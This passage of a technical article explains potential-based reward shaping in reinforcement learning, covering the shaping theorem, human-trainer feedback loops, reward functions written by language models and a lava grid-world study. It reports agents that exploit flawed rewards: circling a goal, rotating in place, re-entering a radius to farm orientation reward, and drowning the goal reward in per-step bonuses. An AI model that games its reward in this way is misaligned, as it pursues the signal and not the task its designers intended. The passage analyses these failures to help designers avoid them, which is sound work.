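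They also tested a less artificial case, in which an agent had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart and received a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This bonus is not potential-based either, but it did much less damage than the one in the grid because the agent has to keep the pole up to collect it repeatedly. The bonus still changes the optimal policy. A pole that stands perfectly still earns no bonus, so the agent does better if it lets the pole sway.

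### The best potential

The theorem guarantees that any potential, even a useless one, preserves the optimal policy, so it does not help the designer choose one. The ideal choice is V*, the value function of the optimal policy. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, V* is γ^(d−1), where d is the distance to the goal. With V* as the potential, a step toward the goal from ten steps away earns 0.9 × V*(9) − V*(10), which is 0. A step in the wrong direction earns 0.9 × V*(11) − V*(10), or −0.074, which is the action gap in the first section's table. The final step also earns 0, because subtracting V*(1), which is 1, cancels the goal reward of 1.

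Every best move now earns 0 and every other move earns less, so the next reward contains all the information about the distant goal. The agent no longer needs to plan ahead or wait for repeated updates to carry the goal reward back through its estimates. The shaped values of the best actions are also 0, which is why Müller and Kudenko's grid learner did well with such rewards when its estimates started at 0. According to Parr, value iteration (a planning method that repeatedly recalculates all the values) finishes in a single round with these rewards if it starts from 0.

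A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues estimated theirs for a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal would get about 0.8 cells closer per step on average, so they set Φ to −d/0.8, where d was the number of rows plus columns to the goal. They also tested a potential half that size.

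In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before it went to the goal, so the trip had five legs. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t was a rough estimate of the number of steps needed and n was the number of legs completed. Subtracting 0.5 amounts to assuming that the agent is halfway along its current leg. The potential depended only on the number of flags collected, not on the agent's position, so the agent received a noticeable bonus whenever it picked one up. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that distance-based and subgoal-based potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

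### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For a learner with a table of values, potential-based shaping is equivalent to the biased starting values that worked best for the mouse. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners. One starts with values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping bonus, while the other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no bonus. If both have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

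The proof is by induction. Suppose the tables have changed equally so far, so that the second learner's values are still higher by exactly Φ(s) in each state s. The two learners now take action a in state s, receive the task reward r and arrive in s′. The first learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

For the second learner it is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

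Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can move outside the maximum, and the two expressions become identical. Both learners therefore make the same change, and the difference between their tables remains Φ.

The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the values within a state, because adding Φ(s) to every value leaves the comparison unchanged. This covers greedy policies, greedy policies with occasional random actions, and the softmax rule, which turns differences in value into probabilities. Wiewiora extends the result to other temporal-difference methods, including those with eligibility traces. For small problems, he advises setting the starting values instead of changing the rewards. Shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous, because the designer cannot fill in a table of starting values for them.

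Because of this equivalence, a potential can ruin exploration just as starting values can, and Wiewiora warns designers to choose it with this in mind. Even a natural choice, the negative distance −d, can cause this problem. In a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, a learner whose values start at 0 will behave as if they had started at −d. That is below 0, the value of wandering forever, and mice whose values started below that level went round in circles.

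In the dead end at distance 3 with γ = 0.9, pushing against the wall earns a bonus of 0.3, so the agent pushes again. The best policy is still to leave, but the agent may take a very long time to discover it. The same potential suits the grid of Ng and colleagues much better, because each step there gives a reward of −1 and the true value of a state is close to the negative of its distance to the goal.

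Some learners explore optimistically, assuming that whatever they have not tried is good. These learners avoid the problem if the potential is at least as high as V* in every state, a condition that *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) cites from earlier work. The potential −d fails this condition in the maze with a goal reward, because V* is never negative there.

### Why the goal needs a potential of zero

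The return with shaping contains the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), where sₙ is the state in which the episode ends. Unlike Φ(s₀), this term depends on the agent's actions. Grześ gives an example with two exits, each one step away from a state with a potential of 0. The first exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit yields a return of 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent does better by taking the first exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. If both exits have a potential of 0, the returns go back to 0 and 100.

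Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping bonus on the last step, but later found that this only moves the problem one step earlier. If the state before the worthless exit has a potential of 1,000, the agent receives a large bonus for entering it, and no later step subtracts it.

A potential of zero at the goal can look wrong to a designer who thinks of potential as closeness, because the states around the goal then have a higher potential. The last step takes back all the bonuses the agent collected on the way, leaving only the goal reward. Using negative distance as the potential avoids this odd appearance because it is already 0 at the goal. But a fall also ends the bicycle's episode, so it must have a potential of 0 as well. A fall 30 metres from the goal then earns a bonus of 30, which only cancels the negative potential of the place where the bicycle fell. The bonuses still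 sum to −Φ(s₀), even though this one looks like a reward for falling.

The rule also explains why adding a constant to every reward could make the agent avoid the goal. The previous section's example used γ = 0.9, a goal reward of 1 and a constant of 0.2. A potential of −2 in every state produces the same bonus, because 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. If the goal shares this potential, wandering forever is still worth more than finishing. If the goal has a potential of 0, the last step earns a bonus of 2 instead of 0.2. Finishing from a cell next to the goal is then worth 3, while wandering forever is worth 2.

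Many programs also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, and Grześ applies the rule to whatever state the agent is in when that happens. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Without this correction, an agent with a distance-based potential would earn more by being close to the goal when time runs out, whether or not it could have reached the goal. The effect shrinks as episodes get longer. At γ = 0.99, the final potential is discounted to 37% of its value after 100 steps and to less than 0.01% after 1,000.

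### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the agent learns, for instance by using the agent's own estimates of the values. The original proof assumed a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, set out to remove this assumption, both for single agents and for several agents learning together. Their bonus attaches a time to each potential:

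F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′.

The sum still telescopes because the program adds a state's potential when the agent enters and subtracts the same number when it leaves. If the potential is 5 on entry and the program raises it to 8 before the agent leaves, the program must still subtract 5. Subtracting the new value would give the agent a net loss of 3. If the potential had instead fallen to 2, subtracting the new value would give it a net gain of 3. Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold here, because a table filled in before training cannot contain potentials that the program computes later.

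Harutyunyan and colleagues used changing potentials to make the bonus that had trapped their grid agent useful. Their program learns a second value function from the negative of the bonus and uses its current estimates as the potential Φ, which depends on the action as well as the state. Once those estimates settle, Φ(s, a) equals −bonus + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, so the shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals the original bonus on average. An agent trained this way learned much faster than one without a bonus.

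However, the guarantee is weaker than the experiment suggests. With this kind of potential, the telescoping sum leaves −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. The researchers start Φ at 0 and argue that the agent can then ignore this difference, but that is true only until Φ moves away from 0. After that, the agent would have to add Φ's current value back to compare the actions correctly.

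In modern training programs, the cancellation can fail in more ways. Many programs store past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them much later. If the potential has changed since, a stored bonus may no longer match the bonus for the next step. Programs also often rescale rewards during training, so the amount added for entering a state and the amount subtracted for leaving it may be on different scales. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods and examines when their guarantees still hold in programs with such features. How quickly a potential can change without destabilising the learner is still unresolved.

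### Repairs made by hand

Many designers use bonuses that are not potential-based and add rules to block the loops they foresee. Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018) did so in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, for agents that navigated London, Paris and New York using Google Street View images. An agent moved between panoramas about 10 metres apart. When it came within 100 metres of its goal, it received a reward, larger for longer journeys, and a new goal.

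Because these rewards were rare, the agent also received early rewards when it was between 100 and 200 metres from the goal. At a distance of d metres, the early reward was (200 − d)/100 times the reward for arriving. An agent could have collected early rewards forever by circling the goal, so the researchers gave them only once per panorama, and only when the agent was getting closer.

These rules stop the circling, but they still reward some routes more than others. An agent that gets 10 metres closer with each panorama collects nine early rewards, together worth 4.5 times the reward for arriving. On a street that runs at an angle to the goal, an agent might get only 5 metres closer each time and collect 19 early rewards, worth 9.5 times the reward for arriving. The slower approach therefore earns about twice as much before discounting. With potential-based shaping, both routes would receive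 the same total bonus.

Mirowski and colleagues also had a concern that potential-based shaping would not have addressed. Their agent received its previous reward as an input, so it could find the goal by following rising rewards without learning to use the goal's description. Giving early rewards over a wider area made learning easier but increased this risk. The researchers kept the radius of this area at 200 metres and relied mainly on a curriculum, which started with goals up to 500 metres away and gradually extended to the whole map.

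A reward that prevents one kind of loop can still allow another. *OVRL-V2* (2023) describes an agent that had to find the place shown in an image. Within a certain radius of the goal, the agent received a reward, taken from earlier work, for turning to face the goal and a penalty for turning away again. It learned to enter the radius facing away, turn toward the goal for the reward, leave, turn around outside, where there was no penalty, and enter again. A potential function would have prevented this because it has a value on both sides of the boundary, so the agent would have lost its gain somewhere on the loop.

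*Sight Over Site* (Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) also rewarded orientation. It trained an inspection robot in simulation to find a spot from which it could see a target. The robot received up to 0.2 per step for facing in the target's direction, even if a wall blocked its view. During training, it often stayed in one place and rotated back and forth until time ran out.

This was probably not the best policy, even under the reward as designed. An episode lasted at most 100 steps, with a penalty of 0.05 per step and 10 for running out of time. After these penalties, a robot that faced the target throughout would end up with about 5. Finding the target earned 10, plus up to about 5 for the distance covered in a typical episode. But a collision also carried a penalty of 10, so a robot that still crashed on most attempts did better by staying where it was, which kept it from learning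 to avoid the walls.

Kuhlmann and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 per step whenever the robot had moved less than about 9 centimetres over the last three steps. The penalty outweighs the reward for facing the target, and they found that it also helped the robot escape other places where it tended to get stuck. Using the robot's orientation as a potential would have removed the gain from staying in place without a new penalty, because the robot would have received the bonus when it turned toward the target and lost it when it turned away. With the complete reward, the robot found the target in 81% of test episodes, with any collision counted as a failure. DD-PPO, an established navigation system trained under rules that let it slide along walls, succeeded in 20%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, since the two systems also differed in their training goals and in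 how they handled collisions.

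## Rewards given by human trainers and written by language models

People who train an agent by praising and scolding it as it moves very often create loops that the agent can repeat to gain reward. A designer who writes the reward as a formula can check it for such loops, but these trainers have no formula to check.

### Praise that adds up

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports six experiments on this kind of training. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to give a reward of 1 and another to give −1, pressing repeatedly for emphasis. A program called TAMER assigns each key press to what the agent was doing a fraction of a second earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's reward for each action in each state, and the agent uses these predictions as its reward.

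Human trainers give more positive than negative reward in total. This was true of 45 of 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive an underpowered car up a hill, and the remaining trainer gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines per game.

If the task ends at the goal, this generosity can discourage the agent from finishing. Some loop is likely to give the agent a net gain in reward, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit, and finishing ends that gain. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for every step toward the goal, including the last, and nothing for steps away, as with the bicycle's one-sided bonus. From the cell next to the goal, repeatedly stepping away and back forever gives a discounted return of γ/(1 − γ²), which is more than the 1 for finishing once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.62.

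The table sets the value of this loop beside the results of a grid-world experiment, described below.

| Discount factor γ | Value of looping beside the goal | Agents that reached the goal five times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 | count not given (7 trainers) |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 of 7 |

At γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to press the reward key about 50 times in a fraction of a second for finishing to be the better choice.

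An earlier paper by Knox and Stone, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, first tested the idea on recorded feedback. They had a new agent learn from each of the reward models of 19 people who had trained the underpowered car, using various discount factors. An episode ended when the car reached the hilltop or after 400 steps. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them led to this result. The agents often did well at first and then got worse as they learned. For every trainer, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and all five repeated a loop.

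Those trainers had taught an agent that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have taught differently if the agent had also counted future reward. The grid-world experiment therefore used the same discount factor during training and testing. The grid had 30 cells, and the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Knox and Stone recruited trainers online, randomly assigned them to the five discount factors, and kept data from 42 of them. Training stopped after the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. The researchers charted the success rates but did not report the counts, though their significance tests match the numbers in the table.

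The trainers did adapt their feedback. At γ = 0, all of them gave more praise than blame, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more blame. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot barely responded to praise: "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." But after training, 35 of the 42 reward models still contained a positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who mostly gave blame. At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than those that did.

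### What short sight costs

With γ = 0, the agent takes the action for which it predicts the most praise, so the total reward around a loop doesn't affect its choice. Earlier projects on human reward had mostly used discount factors between 0 and 0.9, which are lower than usual in reinforcement learning. Knox and Stone first pointed out this pattern, and positive circuits explain why the low discount factors worked.

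The drawback of a short-sighted agent is that the trainer has to teach it the route move by move. It learns only which moves the trainer liked, so it doesn't know what to do in places where it has received no feedback. A far-sighted agent can learn from praise at the goal that the goal is worth reaching, and then find its own way there.

Punishing the agent equally at every step would also remove the loops, but this works only if every way of ending the episode is a success. If a pit lies closer than the goal, the agent can reduce its total punishment by falling in. The trainer would then need another way to show the agent which ending is good, because equal punishment at every step doesn't distinguish the goal from the pit.

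### A goal that leads back to the start

Knox and Stone instead hid the end of the episode from the agent. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start and continues to collect reward. Finishing is now worth the reward for the last step plus everything the agent can earn on later trips. With the trainer who gives 1 for each forward step, walking the route repeatedly earns 1 on every step, or 100 in total at γ = 0.99, while looping beside the goal still earns about 50.

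This repair works because adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best in a task that never ends, so it no longer matters if the rewards are generous overall. The agent would still prefer a loop that earns more reward per step than the route to the goal.

In the continuing version of the grid, 19 of 23 trainers at γ = 0.99 got their agents to the goal five times within 300 steps, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The poor results at γ = 1 are unsurprising because, without discounting, any policy with a positive average reward has an unlimited expected total reward. Among the lower discount factors, success no longer depended on γ.

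Knox and Stone then tested whether the successful agents had learned more than a single route. They started each agent from ten different cells off the shortest path. Of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. When the researchers blocked the shortest path just before the goal, 9 of these 19 agents reached the goal by another route. Only 1 of 14 did at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values. The agents trained at γ = 0.99 may have visited more of the grid during training, which could account for some of their advantage in the first test.

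### Trouble returns when planning is local

The agents in these grid experiments recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step. Larger tasks have too many states for this, and most learning methods mainly update the states near the agent. Knox and Stone therefore tried a planner that simulates paths of 40 steps from the agent's current position. In the continuing task at γ = 0.99, agents that updated every cell first reached the goal after 93 steps on average, while agents with the local planner took 272.

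The cause is probably the same one that made the mouse with low starting values go round in circles. Praise raises the estimates for familiar places, while distant cells, which the planner has never updated, stay at 0. The trainer can't correct this by praising the steps next to the goal, because the agent has to get there first. Higher starting values would help, but Knox and Stone warn that the agent would then seem to ignore its trainer for long periods.

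With the local planner, the continuing version of the task no longer clearly improved the success rate, though weak evidence suggested that it made success more durable. Among agents that completed a perfect trip early on, 4 of 11 later relapsed in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the version that ended at the goal.

Another experiment added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. Agents with the full planner in a continuing task again did best. In the version with real endings, though, the local planner did better than the full one. Knox and Stone suspect that the local planner often failed to find the positive circuits, and so avoided the wrong behaviour that the reward favoured.

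They recommend low discount factors for present applications, where local planning is hard to avoid. They think far-sighted agents with continuing tasks are more promising in the long term, provided someone solves the problem of local updates.

### What people mean by praise

The trainers' behaviour makes more sense if praise is feedback that the last action was right, and looks careless only if praise is a reward for the learner to accumulate. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues designed a task to distinguish these two interpretations.

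Participants trained a cartoon dog to walk along a path to a house without entering a garden. Their feedback ranged from a mild shock, through scolding and praise, to several treats, and the researchers scored it from −1 to 1. The dog could walk a six-step loop, following most of the path and then returning to its starting point through the garden. A teacher who expects the dog to maximise its rewards should ensure that the punishments on this loop outweigh the praise.

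In both experiments, most people gave feedback that added up to a positive total around the loop. In the first, 39 people judged isolated moves by different dogs. The average total was 1.20, and 36 people gave a positive total. In the second, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, and on the last day the dog walked the loop. The average total was 0.67, and 24 people gave a positive total. These figures were lower partly because some teachers gave less praise once the dog knew the way.

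The teachers thought that dogs take future rewards into account. In the first experiment, 92% said that a dog would accept two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise rather than get nothing. On that view, a dog that maximised its rewards would have walked the loop. The same researchers, Ho, Cushman and colleagues, compared the two interpretations again in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, and concluded that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

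An agent that treats such feedback as reward to maximize will find the loop and stay on it. Ho and colleagues instead propose a learner that treats praise as "correct" and blame as "incorrect", and chooses the action with the best feedback in each state. In practice this is the same rule as setting γ = 0, which is a second reason short-sighted agents did well with human trainers.

The rule does not suit every teacher. In the first experiment, 17 of the 39 people broadly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 praised the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. A learner that treats this praise as feedback on each move has no reason to prefer one direction along the path. It would also need to work out whether the teacher is judging the move or the dog's position.

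### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can now write reward functions as code from a description of the task. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied such rewards in 13 simulated tasks. Nine were grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection, and most of these nine require several steps in order. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, but the task itself rewards only reaching the goal. The researchers trained the agents with PPO, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the extra rewards.

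They found two common faults. The more damaging is reward flooding, in which small bonuses at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One reward function for the larger DoorKey grid gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, a loop with three forward steps for each turn is worth about 1.5, while MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal.

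The other common fault is misreading the program's interface, for instance treating the "turn left" command as a step to the left. Complete documentation of the interface prevented these errors. Occasionally the bonuses were also too small to guide the agent.

A bonus that the agent can collect only once, such as 0.2 for picking up the key, cannot cause flooding. Wang and colleagues distinguish these milestone bonuses from bonuses that recur at every step, which can give the agent more reward for a longer episode or a delayed finish. One early reward function also gave 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key with the door still closed. Holding the key indefinitely without opening the door would give a discounted return of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as the largest possible goal reward.

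Milestone bonuses can still change the best policy, because no later penalty cancels them. If the agent could reach the goal without the key, a bonus of 0.2 for picking it up might make an unnecessary detour worthwhile. A detour of 15 steps reduces the value of a goal reward of 1 by only 0.14, while a bonus collected along the way is worth at least 0.17. In DoorKey this does no harm, because the agent needs the key anyway.

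### Revising the code after a trial run

Wang and colleagues tested for these faults and had the language model try to correct them. After the model wrote a reward function, an agent trained with it for 500 episodes. If the agent's average reward was above 0.5 but it succeeded less than 20% of the time, the program sent the model a warning that the agent might be collecting bonuses without doing the task. If the average reward and success rate were both below 0.1, the warning was that the bonuses might be too weak. The model then revised its code, up to three times, before a full training run of 3,000 episodes.

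The table gives success rates over the last 100 episodes, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No extra reward | Model's first attempt | After revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

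In one DoorKey run, the first function included the bonus for holding the key, and the agent succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. The revised functions reached 67% and then 78%. The agent succeeded in 99% of episodes with the final version, which had no recurring bonuses and penalised standing still too long.

In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without any extra reward. In two of the other grid worlds, no method got above 1%.

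The gains on DoorKey and KeyCorridor are large, but it is less clear that the trial runs produced them, because the revision prompt also contained general advice, including a warning against per-step bonuses. When Wang and colleagues removed the advice and the specific warnings, leaving only the success rate and average reward, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring only the general advice raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%.

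In a stricter comparison, the models received the advice and full documentation before their first attempt. Haiku's first functions reached 79.2% on DoorKey, and revision raised this to 94.6%. On KeyCorridor, revision lowered its average from 52.1% to 46.5%. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, started at 91.1% on DoorKey and 84.2% on KeyCorridor, and reached 99.9% on both after revision. DeepSeek V4 Pro was already at 99.5% on DoorKey and improved from 62.7% to 77.9% on KeyCorridor. None of these six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Being told in advance which kinds of bonus to avoid therefore seems to account for much of the improvement.

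The warnings can also do harm. Wang and colleagues tried the method on simulated running and hopping, which have no goal to reach, so the recorded success rate was zero. Every trial run set off the warning about unearned bonuses, and the model responded by deleting useful parts of its reward. With the same amount of training, the hopping robot got a return of 882 with the default reward and 525 with the revised one.

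### Turning a model's judgement into a potential

These generated rewards need not be potential-based, so a mistake in the code can change which policy is optimal. Two other papers from 2026 use a language model only to rate how good a situation looks, with that rating as the potential Φ. By the shaping theorem, wrong ratings can then slow the agent's learning but cannot change the optimal policy.

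Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used models that accept both images and text. Their program shows the model two pictures from the agent's experience, describes the goal and asks which picture is closer to it. A neural network learns a score r(s) from many such answers, such that the probability of preferring the first picture is

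exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The program applies a sigmoid function to the score, which gives a value between 0 and 1, and multiplies the result by 0.9 to get the potential. Terminal states have a potential of 0, so the last step of an episode subtracts the previous state's potential from the reward. Because that potential is always below 1, an agent that enters a terminal goal with a reward of 1 still receives a positive reward. The program also recalculates all stored bonuses whenever the network changes, so the replay buffer doesn't mix old and new potentials.

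Müller and Kudenko tested seven robot-arm tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, with five runs of each method. They used small models to keep the cost down, and the models' accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%. Always choosing the same picture would score 49.5%. One model chose the second picture at least 80% of the time, regardless of the pictures' order.

Even so, agents with the potential learned faster than agents with only the goal reward on every task, though only slightly faster on the two where the answers were no better than chance. For comparison, the researchers added the network's score directly to the reward at each step. This worked about as well on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others. With this method, a picture that the model wrongly rates highly can give the agent almost as much reward per step as the finished task does. In a separate test on a door-opening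 task, the researchers supplied only wrong answers, and the agents still learned to open the door.

However, these experiments do not test whether the agent will finish the task. Each task gave a reward of 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position, and episodes ran for a fixed number of steps. Staying at the goal was the desired behaviour, so no agent could lose future reward by completing the task.

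Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model split the task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. The potential Φ(s, g) is this score for state s and subgoal g, times a constant. They present a proof that the scores cannot change the optimal policy, but their formula has a gap. The bonus for a step is

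F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g),

with the same subgoal in both terms. When the agent completes a subgoal, the program adds the potential of the new state under the old subgoal, but on the next step it subtracts the potential under the new one. Suppose the constant is 1, the agent has just picked up the key for a score of 1, and the same state scores 0.2 for opening the door. The agent then keeps the difference of 0.8, before discounting. This amounts to a milestone bonus, and if the planner could issue the same subgoal again, the agent might collect it repeatedly. Using the new subgoal in the first term would restore the cancellation.

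Hounwanou and colleagues also checked their result on a chain of three states, where the best policy stayed the same under four different potentials. They kept the final state's potential instead of setting it to 0, which can be seen from the value of 0.71 they report for the start when the potential is 1 everywhere. That value is 0.9 + 0.81 − 1, where 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state. None of their four potentials exposed the problem, but a potential of −2 in the final state would have, because finishing would then be worth less than looping forever between the first two states. Scores from 0 to 1 rule out that case, but they could still bias the policy toward the wrong exit in a task with several.

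The training experiment provides no evidence about the shaping, because the researchers had to switch it off when scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. They compared PPO alone with PPO that received the model's subgoals as an extra input, using a small DoorKey grid and three runs each. PPO alone succeeded 28.1% of the time and PPO with subgoals 9.3%, with wide, overlapping uncertainty ranges. The program never registered a completed subgoal. It searched for phrases such as "pick up" and "unlock the door", but the model had written instructions such as "Turn left to face the wall".

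## A grid world with lava: what an unchanged optimum does not protect

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged for any choice of potential. It guarantees nothing about how an agent behaves during training or whether a training run of limited length will find the best policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured both in 160 training runs in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They preregistered their main comparisons, fixing the conditions, measures and statistical tests before the runs began.

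Both tasks use a MiniGrid world of 9 × 9 cells, including the outer walls. The agent starts in the top left corner and has 324 steps to reach the goal in the bottom right. A line of obstacles with a single opening divides the grid, and the layout changes every episode. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × steps/324, so a faster trip earns slightly more.

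The agent learns with PPO and a discount factor γ of 0.99. It sees only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around it, has no memory, and uses a step each time it turns. Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps. Within each task and view size, only the reward differed.

### Straight lines and open paths

The researchers compared two potentials. Each is the negative of the agent's distance from the goal divided by its distance at the start, so it is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One uses the straight-line distance, and the other uses the length of the shortest open path, which a program finds by searching the map. The agent never sees this map, only the rewards calculated from it.

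Suppose the lava fills column 4 except for an opening in row 2. The agent is in column 3, row 5, and the goal is in column 7, row 7. To get through, the agent must first walk up three cells. On the way, its straight-line distance to the goal rises from 4.5 to 6.4, while its path distance falls from 12 to 9. The first step up therefore earns −0.06 under the straight-line potential and +0.09 under the shortest-path potential. The straight-line potential rewards a step down, which takes the agent farther from the opening.

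Path distance had also done better in earlier drone experiments by Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), which Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite. At the highest speed, the success rate was 0% with straight-line distance and 43.75% with path distance. Those experiments used a progress reward that was not potential-based, so the form of the reward could have contributed to the failures. The grid study avoids this confound by using exact potential-based shaping for both distances.

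### Finding the opening

The researchers tested each agent on 20 new maps after every 20,000 training steps. Their main measure, the area under the success curve, is roughly the average success rate over training. An agent that succeeded on every map in every test would score 1.

| Task and view | Goal reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
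| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On LavaCrossing with the 7 × 7 view, the shortest-path potential scored 0.39 higher than the straight-line potential (95% interval 0.18 to 0.60, p = 0.014) and 0.27 higher than the goal reward alone (0.09 to 0.48, p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential scored 0.12 lower than the goal reward alone (interval for the difference −0.39 to 0.16, p = 1.0), so the data do not show whether it helped or harmed. Success rates after training were 93% with the shortest-path potential, 76% with the goal reward alone and 61% with the straight-line potential.

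The p-values are adjusted for the nine comparisons made with this view, but 0.0499 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is stronger with the smaller view, where the shortest-path potential beat the goal reward by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.54, p = 0.007).

With the goal reward alone, 61% of episodes in the first 50,000 steps ended in lava. After about 100,000 steps the agents mostly avoided the lava but ran out of time, and in 88% of these timeouts they never got across. The main obstacle was finding the opening. Agents with the straight-line potential timed out on the near side in 23% of episodes, compared with 6% for the shortest-path potential.

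In SimpleCrossing with the 7 × 7 view, agents trained on the goal reward alone scored 0.89, which left little room for improvement. With the 5 × 5 view, adding the straight-line potential lowered the score by 0.12 (0.07 to 0.16, p = 0.002). A potential that cannot change the best policy therefore slowed learning on an easy task. The shortest-path potential had an even lower average score because three runs failed completely.

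The researchers also asked whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less, since the potential supplies information from outside its view. In a preregistered test, they compared how many steps agents needed after crossing the line and found no clear difference between the two view sizes.

### A small reward for standing far away

The theorem fixes the discounted total of the shaping rewards, but individual steps can still carry misleading ones. The bonus for a step from s to s′ splits into two parts:

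γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The first part rewards progress, and the second depends only on where the agent is after the step. With the shortest-path potential, the second part equals 0.01 × b/B, where b is the current shortest-path length to the goal and B is that length at the start. An agent that turns on the spot therefore earns 0.01 per step at the start and 0.005 halfway to the goal.

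Without discounting, an agent that stays at the start for all 324 steps collects 3.24 in shaping rewards, while a successful trip of 20 steps collects about 1.1, including 1 for progress. With discounting, the agent that stays collects 0.96 and the successful one collects 1. Adding the goal reward to these discounted totals makes success clearly better, as the theorem requires.

In this grid, a step along the path changes the potential by 1/12, or about 0.08, which outweighs the second part. But a robot that moves in tiny steps can receive a bonus with the wrong sign. If its potential is −1 and it backs away until the potential falls to −1.001, it receives a bonus of 0.99 × (−1.001) + 1, or about 0.009. Müller and Kudenko showed in 2025 that any continuous potential has this problem for small enough changes. A positive potential penalises small steps forward instead.

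Their remedy is a potential that grows exponentially. If the new potential is 32 raised to the power of the old one, a step forward earns a positive bonus whenever 32^δ is greater than 1/γ, where δ is the gain in the old potential. At γ = 0.95, any gain above about 0.015 is enough, wherever the agent is. Steps with smaller gains are still penalized, though a larger base lowers this threshold.

### Why lava looks attractive

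The theorem also requires a potential of zero in every terminal state, including lava. An agent that steps into lava from a state with potential Φ therefore receives a shaping reward of −Φ, which is positive here. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives a reward of about 0.5 for a step into lava and at most 0.12 for a step toward the goal.

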